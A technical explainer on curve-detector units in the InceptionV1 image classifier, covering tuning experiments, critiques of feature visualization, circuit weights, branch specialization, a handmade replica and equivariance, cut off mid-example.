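The labels also allow an estimate of how much of the unit's activity is due to curves, but the estimate depends on how the crops are weighted. Strong responses are so rare that they barely show on the graph if every crop counts equally. Most of the images labelled as curves then fall where the unit responds weakly or not at all. For this reason the researchers did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual graph for judging a detector. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real curves that the detector finds. Suppose a million crops contain 1,000 clear curves and a perfect detector finds all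 of them. If the labeller also mistakenly sees a curve in one per cent of 890,000 crops where the detector does not respond, that adds 8,900 false curves. The perfect detector's measured recall is then 1,000 out of 9,900, or about 10 per cent.

Cammarata and colleagues instead weighted each response by its size. If $p(y)$ is the frequency of output $y$, the contribution of that level to the average output is $y\,p(y)$. This makes sense because a tiny output has little effect on the next layer. If the positive outputs follow an exponential distribution with mean $s$, the share of the total that comes from outputs above $t$ is

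$$\left(1 + \frac{t}{s}\right)e^{-t/s}.$$

The 19 per cent of positive outputs that exceed $t \approx 1.68\,s$ make up half of the total output. Since unit 379 is positive on 11 per cent of crops, about 2 per cent of all crops would account for half of its output.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of the unit's activity. The researchers call the measure conservative because strong responses may matter even more than their size suggests. Max pooling, for instance, passes on only the largest value. They attribute the remaining 45 per cent to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. Both surely occur, but 45 per cent is a lot for them to explain, so the 55 per cent figure alone is weak evidence of purity.

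### Rotated photographs and drawn shapes

To test whether the ten units together cover every orientation, the researchers took photographs that excite one unit, rotated them step by step, and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each unit's tuning curve is bell-shaped and centred on its preferred angle, and as one unit's response falls, its neighbour's rises. Ten evenly spaced units would be 36 degrees apart, but the actual spacing is less regular and leaves some gaps. Units that respond to two curves at once help fill them.

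Rotating a crop of a clock's rim by 36 degrees shifts the response from one unit to the next, even though the crop still shows part of a clock. The response must therefore depend on the angle of the curve, whatever object the curve belongs to.

The researchers drew their own curves so that they could vary the radius as well as the angle, and plotted each unit's response to every combination. The drawings that produced the strongest responses, up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average over photographs, had about the same angle and curvature as its feature visualization. Olah and colleagues put the preferred radius at around 60 pixels. Changing the colour of a curve or filling in the shape made little difference. This is the best evidence that the units respond to curves in general, since the drawings differ only in the property being tested.

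On these plots the region of strong response is roughly triangular: the tighter the curve, the wider the range of angles that excites the unit. Geometry explains this. An arc of radius $r$ that crosses a window of width $w$ turns through an angle of

$$2\arcsin\!\left(\frac{w}{2r}\right).$$

The widest receptive field in mixed3b is 91 pixels. Across that width, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels turns through about 99 degrees, while one with a radius of 200 pixels turns through only 26. A tight arc can therefore be rotated away from a detector's preferred angle and still contain a piece that matches it. A full circle contains every direction, so it partly matches all ten curve detectors.

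A curve with a very large radius is almost a straight edge, and the units also respond weakly to straight edges within a narrow band of angles. This suggests they might respond to any shape with the right slope. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew corners made of two straight lines and varied them in the same way. The plots show two bands of weak response, one for each side of the corner, where that side lies along the tangent of the preferred curve. The response is strongest where the bands meet, because the corner as a whole is most like the curve there. Elsewhere along the bands, the other side can point the wrong way and inhibit the unit.

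They then rounded the corner off in stages until it became an arc. The peak response rose at every stage, so roundness matters as well as slope. The weak responses to edges and corners fade gradually as the shape becomes less like an arc, much as line detectors in conv2d2 respond moderately to part of a line. This suggests that these responses are not a second function, which would more likely appear as a separate peak for shapes very unlike a curve. The drawings cannot rule out such a peak for shapes that nobody drew, and Olah and colleagues likewise conclude only that any other effective stimulus must be rare or excite the units less.

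In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) also found units of this kind by testing single units in an image classifier as an electrophysiologist tests neurons. Many units responded selectively to the curvature of a shape's boundary, wherever the shape was. Some came close to the best examples of this tuning in V4, a mid-level area of the primate visual system.

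### Sudden jumps and comb marks

The plots for drawn curves are less smooth than the bell-shaped tuning curves. Thin wisps run through the triangular regions, where a barely visible change in angle or radius shifts the response by several standard deviations. Complex Gabor units show a similar effect.

A curve detector responds to most curves near its preferred angle, but its response to any particular curve is not guaranteed. The drawings varied only two properties, whereas a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers that can change. Cammarata and colleagues expect that small adversarial changes to the pixels could disturb the units much more. They suggest studying such attacks on early neuron families, because the path from the input is short enough to trace completely.

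Another oddity is combing, a weak preference for short lines that extend from a curve at right angles, both inwards and outwards. It is easiest to see in feature visualizations. When the researchers used attribution to trace curves in photographs, combing added unwanted lines along the traced edges. Combing also occurs in line detectors, in nearly every shape detector that depends on lines, and in many other networks, including ones trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of ImageNet.

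Cammarata and colleagues discuss several explanations and do not favour any of them:

- Many curved objects have such lines, for example the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
- The network may use curve detectors to help detect fur.
- Lines at right angles may give the strongest contrast with the curve, since the units respond most negatively to curves at opposing angles.
- Combing may be a side effect of a convenient way to build the detectors.

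The last explanation is that the comb is a side effect of how the network limits inhibition. Stripes beside a line should inhibit a line detector, as in conv2d2, but only by a limited amount. Suppose a detector of horizontal lines has a positive weight of 0.5 from a unit for vertical edges. Horizontal stripes inhibit that vertical unit, but they can't push its output below 0. If its output was 1, the line detector loses at most 0.5, however strong the stripes are. The network therefore gets limited inhibition without a special unit for it. But the positive weight also means that vertical lines excite the detector of horizontal lines, and these vertical lines are the teeth of the comb.

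Combing also appears in networks trained on places. This makes fur a less likely explanation, because detecting fur is less useful for recognizing places. Combing also affects straight lines, which is some evidence against wheels and clocks being the full explanation. Neither observation is decisive. A better test would be to train a network only on images without spokes, rim marks or fur.

Combing may also occur in animals. Cammarata and colleagues mention an experiment that used a procedure similar to feature visualization on a neuron in area V4 of a macaque. One of the images that excited the neuron most was a circular shape with lines sticking outwards. They call this weak evidence, and it comes from only one neuron. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, the images that most excite macaque V4 neurons include curved contours and branching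 structures, which are at best loosely similar to combing.

### Curve units in four successive layers

Units that respond to curves occur in conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a. The researchers compared them using radial tuning curves, which plot the angle of the stimulus as direction and the strength of the response as distance from the centre. A unit that responds to one range of angles appears as a single petal.

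The concentric-curve and combed-edge units of conv2d2 also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Cammarata and colleagues call this weak response an echo, and it appears as a small petal 180 degrees from the large one. Mixed3a has curve units that do not prefer nested arcs and that resemble those of mixed3b in many ways, but they still have echoes. The mixed3b units do not. The next section examines the weights, which can show how the network removes the echoes.

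An echo makes a unit's output ambiguous, since a moderate value could mean a faint arch or a strong bowl. Later units that combine curves into circles or spirals depend on which way each piece bends, so inputs without echoes are more useful to them.

The curve units of mixed4a are harder to describe. Many are in the layer's 5×5 branch, which seems to specialise in three-dimensional geometry. Unit 406, for example, looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. Photographs show that this is because the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The rim of a cup looks like an ellipse from that viewpoint, so Cammarata and colleagues think the unit is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

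They use this unit as an example of how subjective such descriptions can be, because what it detects could reasonably be named after either an abstract shape or a familiar object. Unit 406 also shows a limit of drawn stimuli, since someone who tested it only with drawn curves would have found three preferred angles without learning the reason for them.

### How far feature visualizations can be trusted

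Feature visualization is among the main arguments for causality, and later work has questioned it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that one can alter a network so that its feature visualizations are completely misleading, while it handles photographs almost exactly as before. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that feature visualization is producing. With a large constant $k$, they then built a new unit $A$:

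$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C.$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualization, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. The researchers modified every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. The trick works because the classifier could tell the two kinds of image apart 99.5 per cent of the time.

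Nobody tampered with the InceptionV1 that Cammarata and colleagues studied, so a mathematical result in the same paper is more relevant. A feature visualization approximates the input at which a function is largest, which gives very little information about its values at other inputs. For example, two units could respond equally to a perfect arc and not at all to a straight line, while one also responds strongly to the slightest bend and the other only to nearly perfect arcs. The same images would excite both units most and least. Geirhos and colleagues prove that without strong further assumptions, no method of interpreting these two extreme images can guarantee better predictions for other images than always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest response.

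The theorem concerns the worst case and does not establish how often training produces such functions. It does not imply that the feature visualizations of curve detectors are wrong, but it shows why the experiments on intermediate responses were necessary. The two imaginary units would respond differently to the series of shapes between a corner and an arc.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. For ten classes, they compared each layer's activity in response to photographs of the class with its activity in response to the class's feature visualizations. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The feature visualizations scored near 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, and then the score rose. The images' unusual look does not fully explain the low scores, because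 photographs from two other collections, one of which shares no classes with ImageNet, were much more similar within a class.

This test covers only units in the last layer, where the researchers know for certain what each unit should detect. A picture of a cat can excite the cat unit while having unnatural edges and textures, and Geirhos and colleagues accept such differences in simple features. A curve detector has only four layers below it, which leaves much less room for the picture and the photographs to excite it through different paths in the network. The result is a good reason to distrust pictures of whole objects, but it provides little evidence about pictures of curves.

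In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a unit will do. They showed participants either feature visualizations or dataset photographs that strongly excite a unit of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would also do so. Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with feature visualizations and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Photographs were more helpful in most layers.

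*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people distinguish what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies it, which the previous experiment did not test. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the one they thought would excite the unit more. They were right about 67 per cent of the time with feature visualizations, about as often with dataset examples, and 60 per cent of the time with no example images. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have been right 63 per cent of the time.

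This is fair evidence against the idea that the pictures make causes obvious. However, the squares were 90 pixels wide, and the receptive fields in mixed3b are at most 91. Such a square can hide everything that a curve detector responds to at one position, so the test can show which location matters but not which feature there. Zimmermann and colleagues also took their units from the 3×3 and pooling branches, whereas unit 379 is in the 5×5 branch.

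Since then, researchers have tried to improve feature visualization and to measure its quality. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares methods by how closely their images resemble photographs of the right class and by whether other networks also recognise them. It proposes three scores and states that none is sufficient alone. *VITAL* (2025) tests a newer method on ResNet-50, another image classifier. The network classified an image of a Maltese dog from an older method, MACO, as "silky terrier", with "coral reef" in second place. It classified the new method's image correctly, with a score of 98 per cent. These comparisons again concern whole objects, and the theorem still applies to better-looking images because it covers any method that shows only the extremes.

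Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence such as dataset examples. The case for curve detectors mostly meets this standard. The evidence from the distribution of responses, rotated photographs, drawn curves and rounded corners does not depend on feature visualization. The hand labels used it only to set the angle that counts as correct, and the tuning curves give that angle independently. Attribution partly depends on it, because the contributions are calculated with plain arithmetic but the pictures made from them are feature visualizations. The weights provide separate evidence. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) used drawn curves to show that units with hand-set weights respond much like the trained ones.

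Drawn curves are as unlike photographs as feature visualizations are, and a response 24 standard deviations above average is far outside the usual range. They are still more trustworthy than feature visualizations because the experimenter chooses them in advance, instead of searching for whatever excites the unit most, and includes shapes that excite it moderately or not at all. Their results also agree with those from photographs.

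Combing has less support of this kind, because most of the evidence for it comes from feature visualizations and attribution pictures made the same way. A simple check would be to compare the detectors' responses to the same curves drawn with and without teeth.

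## How curve detectors are assembled from lines and smaller curves

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and early curve detectors in the layer below. The early curve detectors respond most strongly to smaller curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues traced the connections back to Gabor filters in the first layer. The Gabor filters feed rudimentary line detectors called proto-lines, which feed both the line detectors and the early curve detectors.

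### Weights along the tangent

In the steps of this chain that build shapes, detectors in one family have positive weights to a detector in the next wherever their orientation matches the tangent of the new shape. The tangent at a point on a curve is the straight line that touches the curve there and runs in the same direction. On an arch, the tangent is level at the top, rises on the left flank and falls on the right, so an arch detector has positive weights from level lines at its top, rising lines on its left and falling lines on its right. The tangent of a straight line is the line itself, so a line detector in conv2d2 has positive weights from edges at its own angle all along its length.

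How far the tangent turns depends on the radius. At a horizontal distance $x$ from the top of an arch with radius $r$, its tilt is

$$\arcsin\!\left(\frac{x}{r}\right).$$

Neighbouring positions in mixed3a are eight pixels apart, so the outermost columns of a 5×5 filter lie 16 pixels from the centre. At that distance, a curve with the preferred radius of about 60 pixels tilts only about 15 degrees from its direction at the centre. The lines that form the curve within a single filter therefore differ little in angle.

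The same rule applies to early curve detectors, which respond to small curves. Olah and colleagues show the 25 weights between an early curve detector and a full curve detector of the same orientation. The strong positive weights form the shape of the larger curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. A small curve adds to the response if it touches the large one and bends the same way. When the two detectors differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger on one side. For example, an early detector of left-leaning arches has its strongest weights on the left side of the larger curve, where its angle fits best.

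Early curves of the opposite orientation have negative weights, and these lie along the same path. For a detector of arches the signs look roughly like this:

```
 from early arches      from early bowls

  .  .  .  .  .          .  .  .  .  .
  .  +  +  +  .          .  −  −  −  .
  +  .  .  .  +          −  .  .  .  −
  .  .  .  .  .          .  .  .  .  .
  .  .  .  .  .          .  .  .  .  .
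```

The negative weights follow the path of the arch rather than forming a bowl, because a small bowl on that path is evidence that the line there belongs to some other shape. An arch and a bowl that touch at a single point have the same tangent there, so a line detector at that point responds equally to both. The early curve detectors distinguish them by the direction of the bend.

These pictures show especially clean examples of the circuit. For their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues picked four detectors a quarter turn apart because they had clean weights and were evenly spaced. *Zoom In* makes the broader claim that every pair of early and full curve detectors in similar orientations has positive weights along the curve.

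The weights also provide evidence about whether curve detectors have a second function, since any such function would need its own positive weights. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that suggested one, but they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. These could matter in combination, since a hundred weights of 0.02 acting together have as much effect as a single weight of 2. The large weights make a strong second function unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

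### A toy curve detector

A toy unit with five weights shows how the rule works. Its numbers are invented, not taken from InceptionV1. The unit covers three positions along an arch, and at each one it has a weight of +1 from the line detector that matches the arch there. The matching line rises at 30 degrees on the left, is level in the centre, and falls at 30 degrees on the right. At the left and right positions, the unit also has a weight of −1 from the line detector with the opposite tilt. The bias is −1.5.

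Each line detector outputs 1 for a line at its own angle, 0.5 for a line 30 degrees off and 0 for a line 60 degrees off. On an arch, all three matching detectors output 1. The two detectors with the opposite tilt are 60 degrees off and output 0, so the pre-activation is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. On a level line, the rising and falling detectors at each outer position both output 0.5 and cancel. On a bowl, the lines at the outer positions are the ones that inhibit the unit.

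| Stimulus | Left | Centre | Right | Bias | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 − 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Level line | 0.5 − 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Bowl | 0 − 1 | 1 | 0 − 1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

Unit 379's responses to photographs follow the same order, and the toy also matches them on some intermediate cases. Hiding the right third of the arch lowers the pre-activation to 0.5, a weak positive response like those to imperfect curves. Rotating the arch by 30 degrees (ignoring the small change in position) gives −0.5, the same as for a straight line. In *Curve Detectors*, the images with responses near zero also include both straight lines and curves well off the preferred angle. Rotating the arch by 60 degrees lowers the toy's pre-activation to −2.5.

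The toy model would still rank the three shapes correctly without its negative weights. The sums before the bias would be 3 for the arch, 2 for the line and 1 for the bowl, and a bias of −2.5 would leave only the arch above zero. With the negative weights, the sums are 3, 1 and −1, so the gaps between them are twice as wide.

Texture is a harder case because a patch of dense cross-hatching has lines at every angle, so all five line detectors may output 1. Without negative weights, the sum is 3, the same as for a perfect arch, and no bias can separate the two. With negative weights, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, and adding the bias brings it below zero. The toy model therefore needs inhibition to respond to an arch but not to a texture that contains all the same lines.

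The arch in the toy example is more sharply curved than is realistic. A tilt of 30 degrees at a distance of 16 pixels gives a radius of 32 pixels, about half the radius that the trained units respond to most strongly. Suppose the outer lines tilt by a more realistic 15 degrees, and a line detector outputs 0.75 for a line 15 degrees off. The opposite tilts are then only 30 degrees apart, so the unwanted detectors output 0.5 on the arch, and the curve detector's pre-activation drops from 1.5 to 0.5. Its pre-activation on a level line stays at −0.5. Lines alone therefore separate a gentle arch from a straight line only half as well, which may be one reason trained curve detectors also depend on early curves.

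### How the echoes disappear

The negative weights from opposing curves can also remove the echoes of the mixed3a units, their weak responses to curves that face the opposite way. Suppose an early arch detector outputs 1 for an arch and 0.3 for a bowl, and an early bowl detector does the reverse. A later unit with a weight of 1 from the arch detector, and no other input, would inherit the echo and output 0.3 for a bowl. Now add a weight of −1 from the bowl detector:

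$$\text{arch: } 1 - 0.3 = 0.7, \qquad \text{bowl: } 0.3 - 1 = -0.7.$$

The ReLU sets the second number to zero, which removes the echo. The inhibition can be weaker than the excitation. If the echo is a fraction $e$ of the main response, and the two weights are $w_+$ and $-w_-$, the echo vanishes whenever $w_- \geq e\,w_+$. In this example, a weight of −0.3 is enough, and it lowers the response to an arch only from 1 to 0.91.

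The trained weights have the right signs in the right places to remove the echoes. They may not be the only reason the echoes disappear, since the line detectors and the bias also keep the unit's activation low when it receives a bowl. One way to test this is to set the negative weights from opposing early curves to zero, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the echoes return in mixed3b.

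### Separate parts for separate angles

If a network builds round shapes out of arcs, as the chain implies, it should be possible to take a round-shape detector apart. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) reports an attempt to do this with a circle detector in the fourth convolutional layer of AlexNet. The method prunes, or deletes, weights, aiming to keep only those the detector needs to respond as before to a chosen set of images. The remaining weights form a subcircuit for those images.

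The subcircuits for arcs at different rotations had distinct weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared a subcircuit. This circle detector therefore seems to combine parts for separate angles, with its tolerance of different radii coming from within each part. This fits the suspicion that InceptionV1's curve detectors get their tolerance of different radii from the concentric-curve units.

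Pruning might produce different subcircuits for any two sets of images. To check this, the researchers took another unit, which responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, and randomly split its images into two halves. The two resulting subcircuits overlapped heavily, as they should if the method finds only real divisions. The evidence still comes from one circle detector in an older network. It shows that the detector's parts can be separated, but not that each part follows the tangent rule.

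*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a chain much like that of *Curve Circuits* in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them instead of sliding filters over the image. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in each layer, then estimated how much each feature contributes to later ones. They traced a feature that responds to the upper half of round shapes. Colour contrast features in the first layer fed a line detector in the second. Line detectors fed a curve detector in the third layer, and line and curve detectors together fed the larger curve detector in the fourth.

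The order of assembly is the same, and the last step also uses both lines and smaller curves. However, the method averages each feature over all the patches of the image, so it can show which features contribute to a curve but not whether they do so along its tangent.

### Why the curve units share a branch

All ten curve detectors are in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. So are the layer's other curve-related units, including those for double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. Voss and colleagues count thirty of them in *Branch Specialization* (2021), although the branch has only 96 of the layer's 480 units. If training had scattered these thirty at random over the layer, the probability that all of them would land in this branch is

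$$\frac{96}{480}\times\frac{95}{479}\times\cdots\times\frac{67}{451} \approx 2\times 10^{-23}.$$

That rules out chance, but specialisation is not the only other explanation. The curve units may be in the 5×5 branch simply because it has the largest filters, which make curves easiest to detect. Between the outer columns of a 5×5 filter, the tangent of a curve with a radius of 60 pixels turns by about 31 degrees, compared with 15 degrees for a 3×3 filter.

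Voss and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to mixed3a, which has similar features at the same spacing and also has a 5×5 branch. That branch contains no curve units. It specialises in colour, and its 32 units include all nine of the layer's detectors for black-and-white against colour. They argue that if filter size alone determined what a branch specialises in, the two 5×5 branches should have turned out alike. This argument is fair but not conclusive, because the early curves of mixed3a are smaller and may fit well enough into a 3×3 filter, while the curves of mixed3b may not. Retraining the network with the filter sizes of its branches swapped would help settle the question.

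Their own explanation is a feedback loop during training. The 5×5 branch starts with a bottleneck, which can pass on only a limited amount of information, followed by the 5×5 filters. If the bottleneck happens to carry slightly more information about lines than about colour early in training, gradient descent can build curve units after it more easily than colour units. Once some curve units exist, better information about lines reduces the network's errors further, so gradient descent strengthens the line signals in the bottleneck, and more curve units form. Placing related units together also saves capacity, because lines and early curves need to pass through only one bottleneck. Nobody seems to have observed this process in mixed3b. Copies of the network saved at different stages of training would show whether curve units start out spread over several branches.

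There is better evidence that the same specialisations recur. AlexNet's first layers are split into two branches so that the network could be trained on two graphics processors. The black-and-white Gabor filters ended up in one branch and the colour detectors in the other. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the first layers of other networks, or train on photographs of places.

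Voss and colleagues suspect that branches bring out a structure that networks have anyway. To check, they used the sizes of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, to find the main pattern in how units connect. The largest division was again between colour and black-and-white. The evidence is weaker for curves. They report that branches specialising in curves seem to be common, but they have examined only this one carefully.

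*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends the finding to deeper layers, reporting specialised 5×5 branches in all five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. Gorton used the clustering in practice, training a sparse autoencoder for mixed3b on the 5×5 branch alone because features probably stay in the branch whose filter size suits them best. Given the thirty units, this was a sensible way to save computation, but the search could not have found curve features spread over several branches.

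The ten detectors share a branch and therefore its bottleneck channels, so any error from ignoring the ReLU there can affect all ten at once. This makes finding the same weight pattern in every unit weaker evidence against such an error than if the units had separate bottlenecks.

### A network written by hand

Someone who expects to find curves may see them in any orderly pattern, so reading an algorithm off the weights could be wishful thinking. Olah therefore used the algorithm to build a network from scratch. A small Python program set about 50,000 parameters without copying the trained ones, creating hundreds of units over five layers that ended in a set of curve detectors. Cammarata later expanded the network for *Curve Circuits*.

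The ten trained curve detectors have 64,000 expanded weights from mixed3a alone, so 50,000 is not a large number here. A person also had to make fewer than 50,000 decisions, because a short program can write a whole family by repeating one pattern at successive angles. This makes the test more informative. Someone who adjusted 50,000 numbers freely could imitate almost any set of responses, but a few rules about tangents and opposing curves leave little room for that.

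Cammarata and colleagues gave the handmade and trained units the same drawn curves. The handmade units' responses approximate those of the trained units across a range of radii and angles. The trained units also respond in much the same way to curves of different colours and textures, but the handmade units do not.

The match shows that the algorithm is sufficient to produce units that respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do. It connects Gabor filters, lines and early curves along tangents, with inhibition from opposing curves. The thousands of small, unexplained weights in the trained network are therefore unnecessary, at least for drawn curves. Before the test, it was reasonable to suspect that those weights produced the responses and that the visible pattern was a by-product.

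The handmade network does not by itself show that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, because different weights can produce similar responses. In the toy unit, for example, the order of its responses to the arch, the line and the bowl is the same with or without the negative weights. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm comes from its trained weights, which have the predicted signs along the predicted paths. The handmade network is still needed to show that this pattern is enough to detect curves, since the trained weights alone do not show that.

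Olah called the exercise a clean-room reimplementation. In the software industry, this usually means that one team describes what a program does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. The handmade network was less independent than that. Olah did not copy the original's weights but already knew a good deal about how it worked, and was the first to work out how curve units are built from lines and edges, according to the credits of *Curve Circuits*. In a stricter version, someone who had never looked inside InceptionV1 would build the network from the written description.

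The failure on colour and texture is a serious one for a detector that has to work on photographs.

 

A drawn arc on a white page is the only edge in the image. In a photograph, the edge of a cup may change from light against dark to dark against light along its length, or differ from the background only in hue, with wood grain running across it. The trained network uses colour and texture units at several stages to tolerate this variation, including colour-contrast units that feed line detectors. The handmade network reproduces the geometry but not this tolerance.

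A more demanding test would put the handmade units into InceptionV1 in place of the trained ones and measure how well the network still names objects. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement. The natural score compares three versions of the network:

$$\text{accuracy recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{handmade}} - A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{removed}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{trained}}$ is the accuracy of the original network, $A_{\text{removed}}$ its accuracy when each curve detector outputs only its average value, and $A_{\text{handmade}}$ its accuracy with the handmade replacements. If these were 69, 67 and 68 per cent, the handmade units would recover half of the accuracy lost by removing the curve detectors. The score is informative only if removing the detectors lowers accuracy noticeably. If other units carry much of the same information, accuracy may barely fall,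 and even a perfect replacement would have almost nothing to recover.

Experiments of this general kind are feasible. Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks from InceptionV1 caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a ratio of the same form to measure how much of a network's score for the correct class is left when only a chosen circuit is kept. On one transformer, the ratio averaged 94 per cent across circuits of different sizes. But those circuits keep learned features, so the result does not show how well weights set by hand would do.

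*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) measured the accuracy of untrained weights on a much simpler task, recognising handwritten digits. Researchers asked the language model Astra to write all the weights of a small network without access to the images. Astra's design loosely resembled the lower part of the curve circuit. A first layer detected strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and a second layer compared them with several variants of each digit. The networks averaged about 49 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing, but fell far short of trained networks. Networks that Astra wrote for rotated digits did equally well on those but scored only 18 to 22 per cent on upright ones, so their weights depended on the shapes being at a particular angle. These networks did all of the classification themselves, whereas handmade curve detectors would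 pass their outputs to trained layers, which might compensate for some errors and magnify others.

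## How connection weights repeat across a family

Olah's program generated a whole family of handmade curve detectors by repeating one pattern of weights at successive angles. The trained weights of InceptionV1 repeat in a similar way, although nothing in the network's design requires it. Equivariance, the mathematical idea behind this repetition, predicts which weights in a family should be equal, so researchers can check the trained weights against this prediction.

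### Shifting an image and rotating a curve

A function $f$ is equivariant to a transformation $g$ if transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output:

$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x).$$

The filter from the first section turned columns of brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into the outputs 0, 2, 2, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the columns become 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the outputs become 0, 0, 2, 2, which are the original outputs shifted by one place. Convolution guarantees this matching shift as long as the filter visits every position. Pooling and filters that move two pixels at a time weaken the guarantee, because a shift of one pixel then has no exact counterpart in the output.

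Olah and colleagues let $f(x)$ be the list of the ten curve detectors' outputs at one position in an image. On the input side of the equation, $g$ rotates the image around that position by 36 degrees. On the output side, it moves each number one place along the list and puts the last number at the front. If a curve produces the outputs (5, 1, 0, …, 0), the rotated curve should produce (0, 5, 1, 0, …, 0). Invariance is the special case in which $g$ leaves the output unchanged.

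Some families repeat after less than a full turn. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees. InceptionV1 also has detectors for hatched textures, which repeat after 90 degrees.

The ten curve detectors satisfy the definition only roughly. They are unevenly spaced, so at some orientations no single unit responds strongly to a curve, though Gorton found combinations of units that respond in several of these gaps. A unit's wiring may also differ from its neighbours'. The pixel grid adds further error, because a turn of 36 degrees requires calculating each new pixel value from several old ones, while a quarter turn moves every pixel exactly onto the place of another. Many measurements of equivariance therefore use only quarter turns.

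Rotation is one of several transformations that link units in InceptionV1:

| Transformation | Examples | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | edges, lines, curves | early layers |
| Hue | units for one hue surrounded by the opposite hue | up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Scale | circles of different sizes | small ones in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Reflection | dog snouts facing left or right, S-curves and their mirror images | middle layers |

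The change from rotation to reflection makes sense for a network trained on photographs. A short edge can lie at any angle, but dogs are seldom upside down and probably face left about as often as right.

Copies at different scales usually belong to different layers, so they are not a family in the strict sense. Olah and colleagues also include looser cases, such as long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog-head detector. These fit the definition even less well, because no simple operation on a photograph lengthens a dog's snout, and repeated lengthening, unlike repeated rotation, never leads back to the original.

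### Which weights have to match

Suppose that two families in successive layers are both equivariant to rotation. Write $T(a)$ for the unit that takes over from unit $a$ when the image rotates. Now imagine an image in which only the early unit $a$ is active, with an output of 1. A later unit $b$ then receives exactly the weight from $a$ to $b$. After the rotation only $T(a)$ is active, so the later unit $T(b)$ receives the weight from $T(a)$ to $T(b)$. Equivariance requires $T(b)$ to receive the same input from the rotated image as $b$ received from the original. Therefore

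$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

The units of the later family must also share the same bias. The ReLU adds no further condition because it acts on each unit separately, so setting the negative numbers in a list to zero and then reordering the list gives the same result as reordering it first.

In a convolutional layer, each weight also has a position $d$ within the filter, and rotating the image moves the positions too. If $R$ rotates positions around the filter's centre, the full rule is

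$$W_{a\to b}(d) = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}(R\,d).$$

The sketch below applies it to the weights from early curve detectors to larger ones. On the left are the positive weights from early arches to an arch detector. A quarter turn clockwise gives the weights on the right, from early curves that bulge to the right to a detector of larger curves that do the same:

```
 .  .  .  .  .        .  .  +  .  .
 .  +  +  +  .        .  .  .  +  .
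 +  .  .  .  +        .  .  .  +  .
 .  .  .  .  .        .  .  .  +  .
 .  .  .  .  .        .  .  +  .  .
```

This double change is easy to get wrong. One of the researchers recalls people making mistakes at the whiteboard in 2012 when they tried to work out how rotated and shifted features should interact.

For smaller rotations the rule can hold only approximately, because a five-by-five grid of weights does not line up with itself when rotated by 36 degrees. Two families may also have different numbers of units, so some units have no exact partner. A looser version of the rule still makes sense, in which the weight between two curve units depends mainly on the difference between their angles and on where the smaller curve lies along the larger one.

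### Four curves and sixteen weights

A small example with invented numbers leaves out positions and biases. Take four early curve detectors and four later ones, each a quarter turn from the next. Each later detector has a weight of 2 from the early detector at the same angle, 0 from those at 90 degrees to it, and −1 from the opposite one. In the table of weights, each row belongs to one later detector:

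```
 2   0  −1   0
 0   2   0  −1
−1   0   2   0
 0  −1   0   2
```

Suppose that a curve excites the first early detector strongly and the second weakly, so that their outputs are (3, 1, 0, 0). The later detectors then have these pre-activations:

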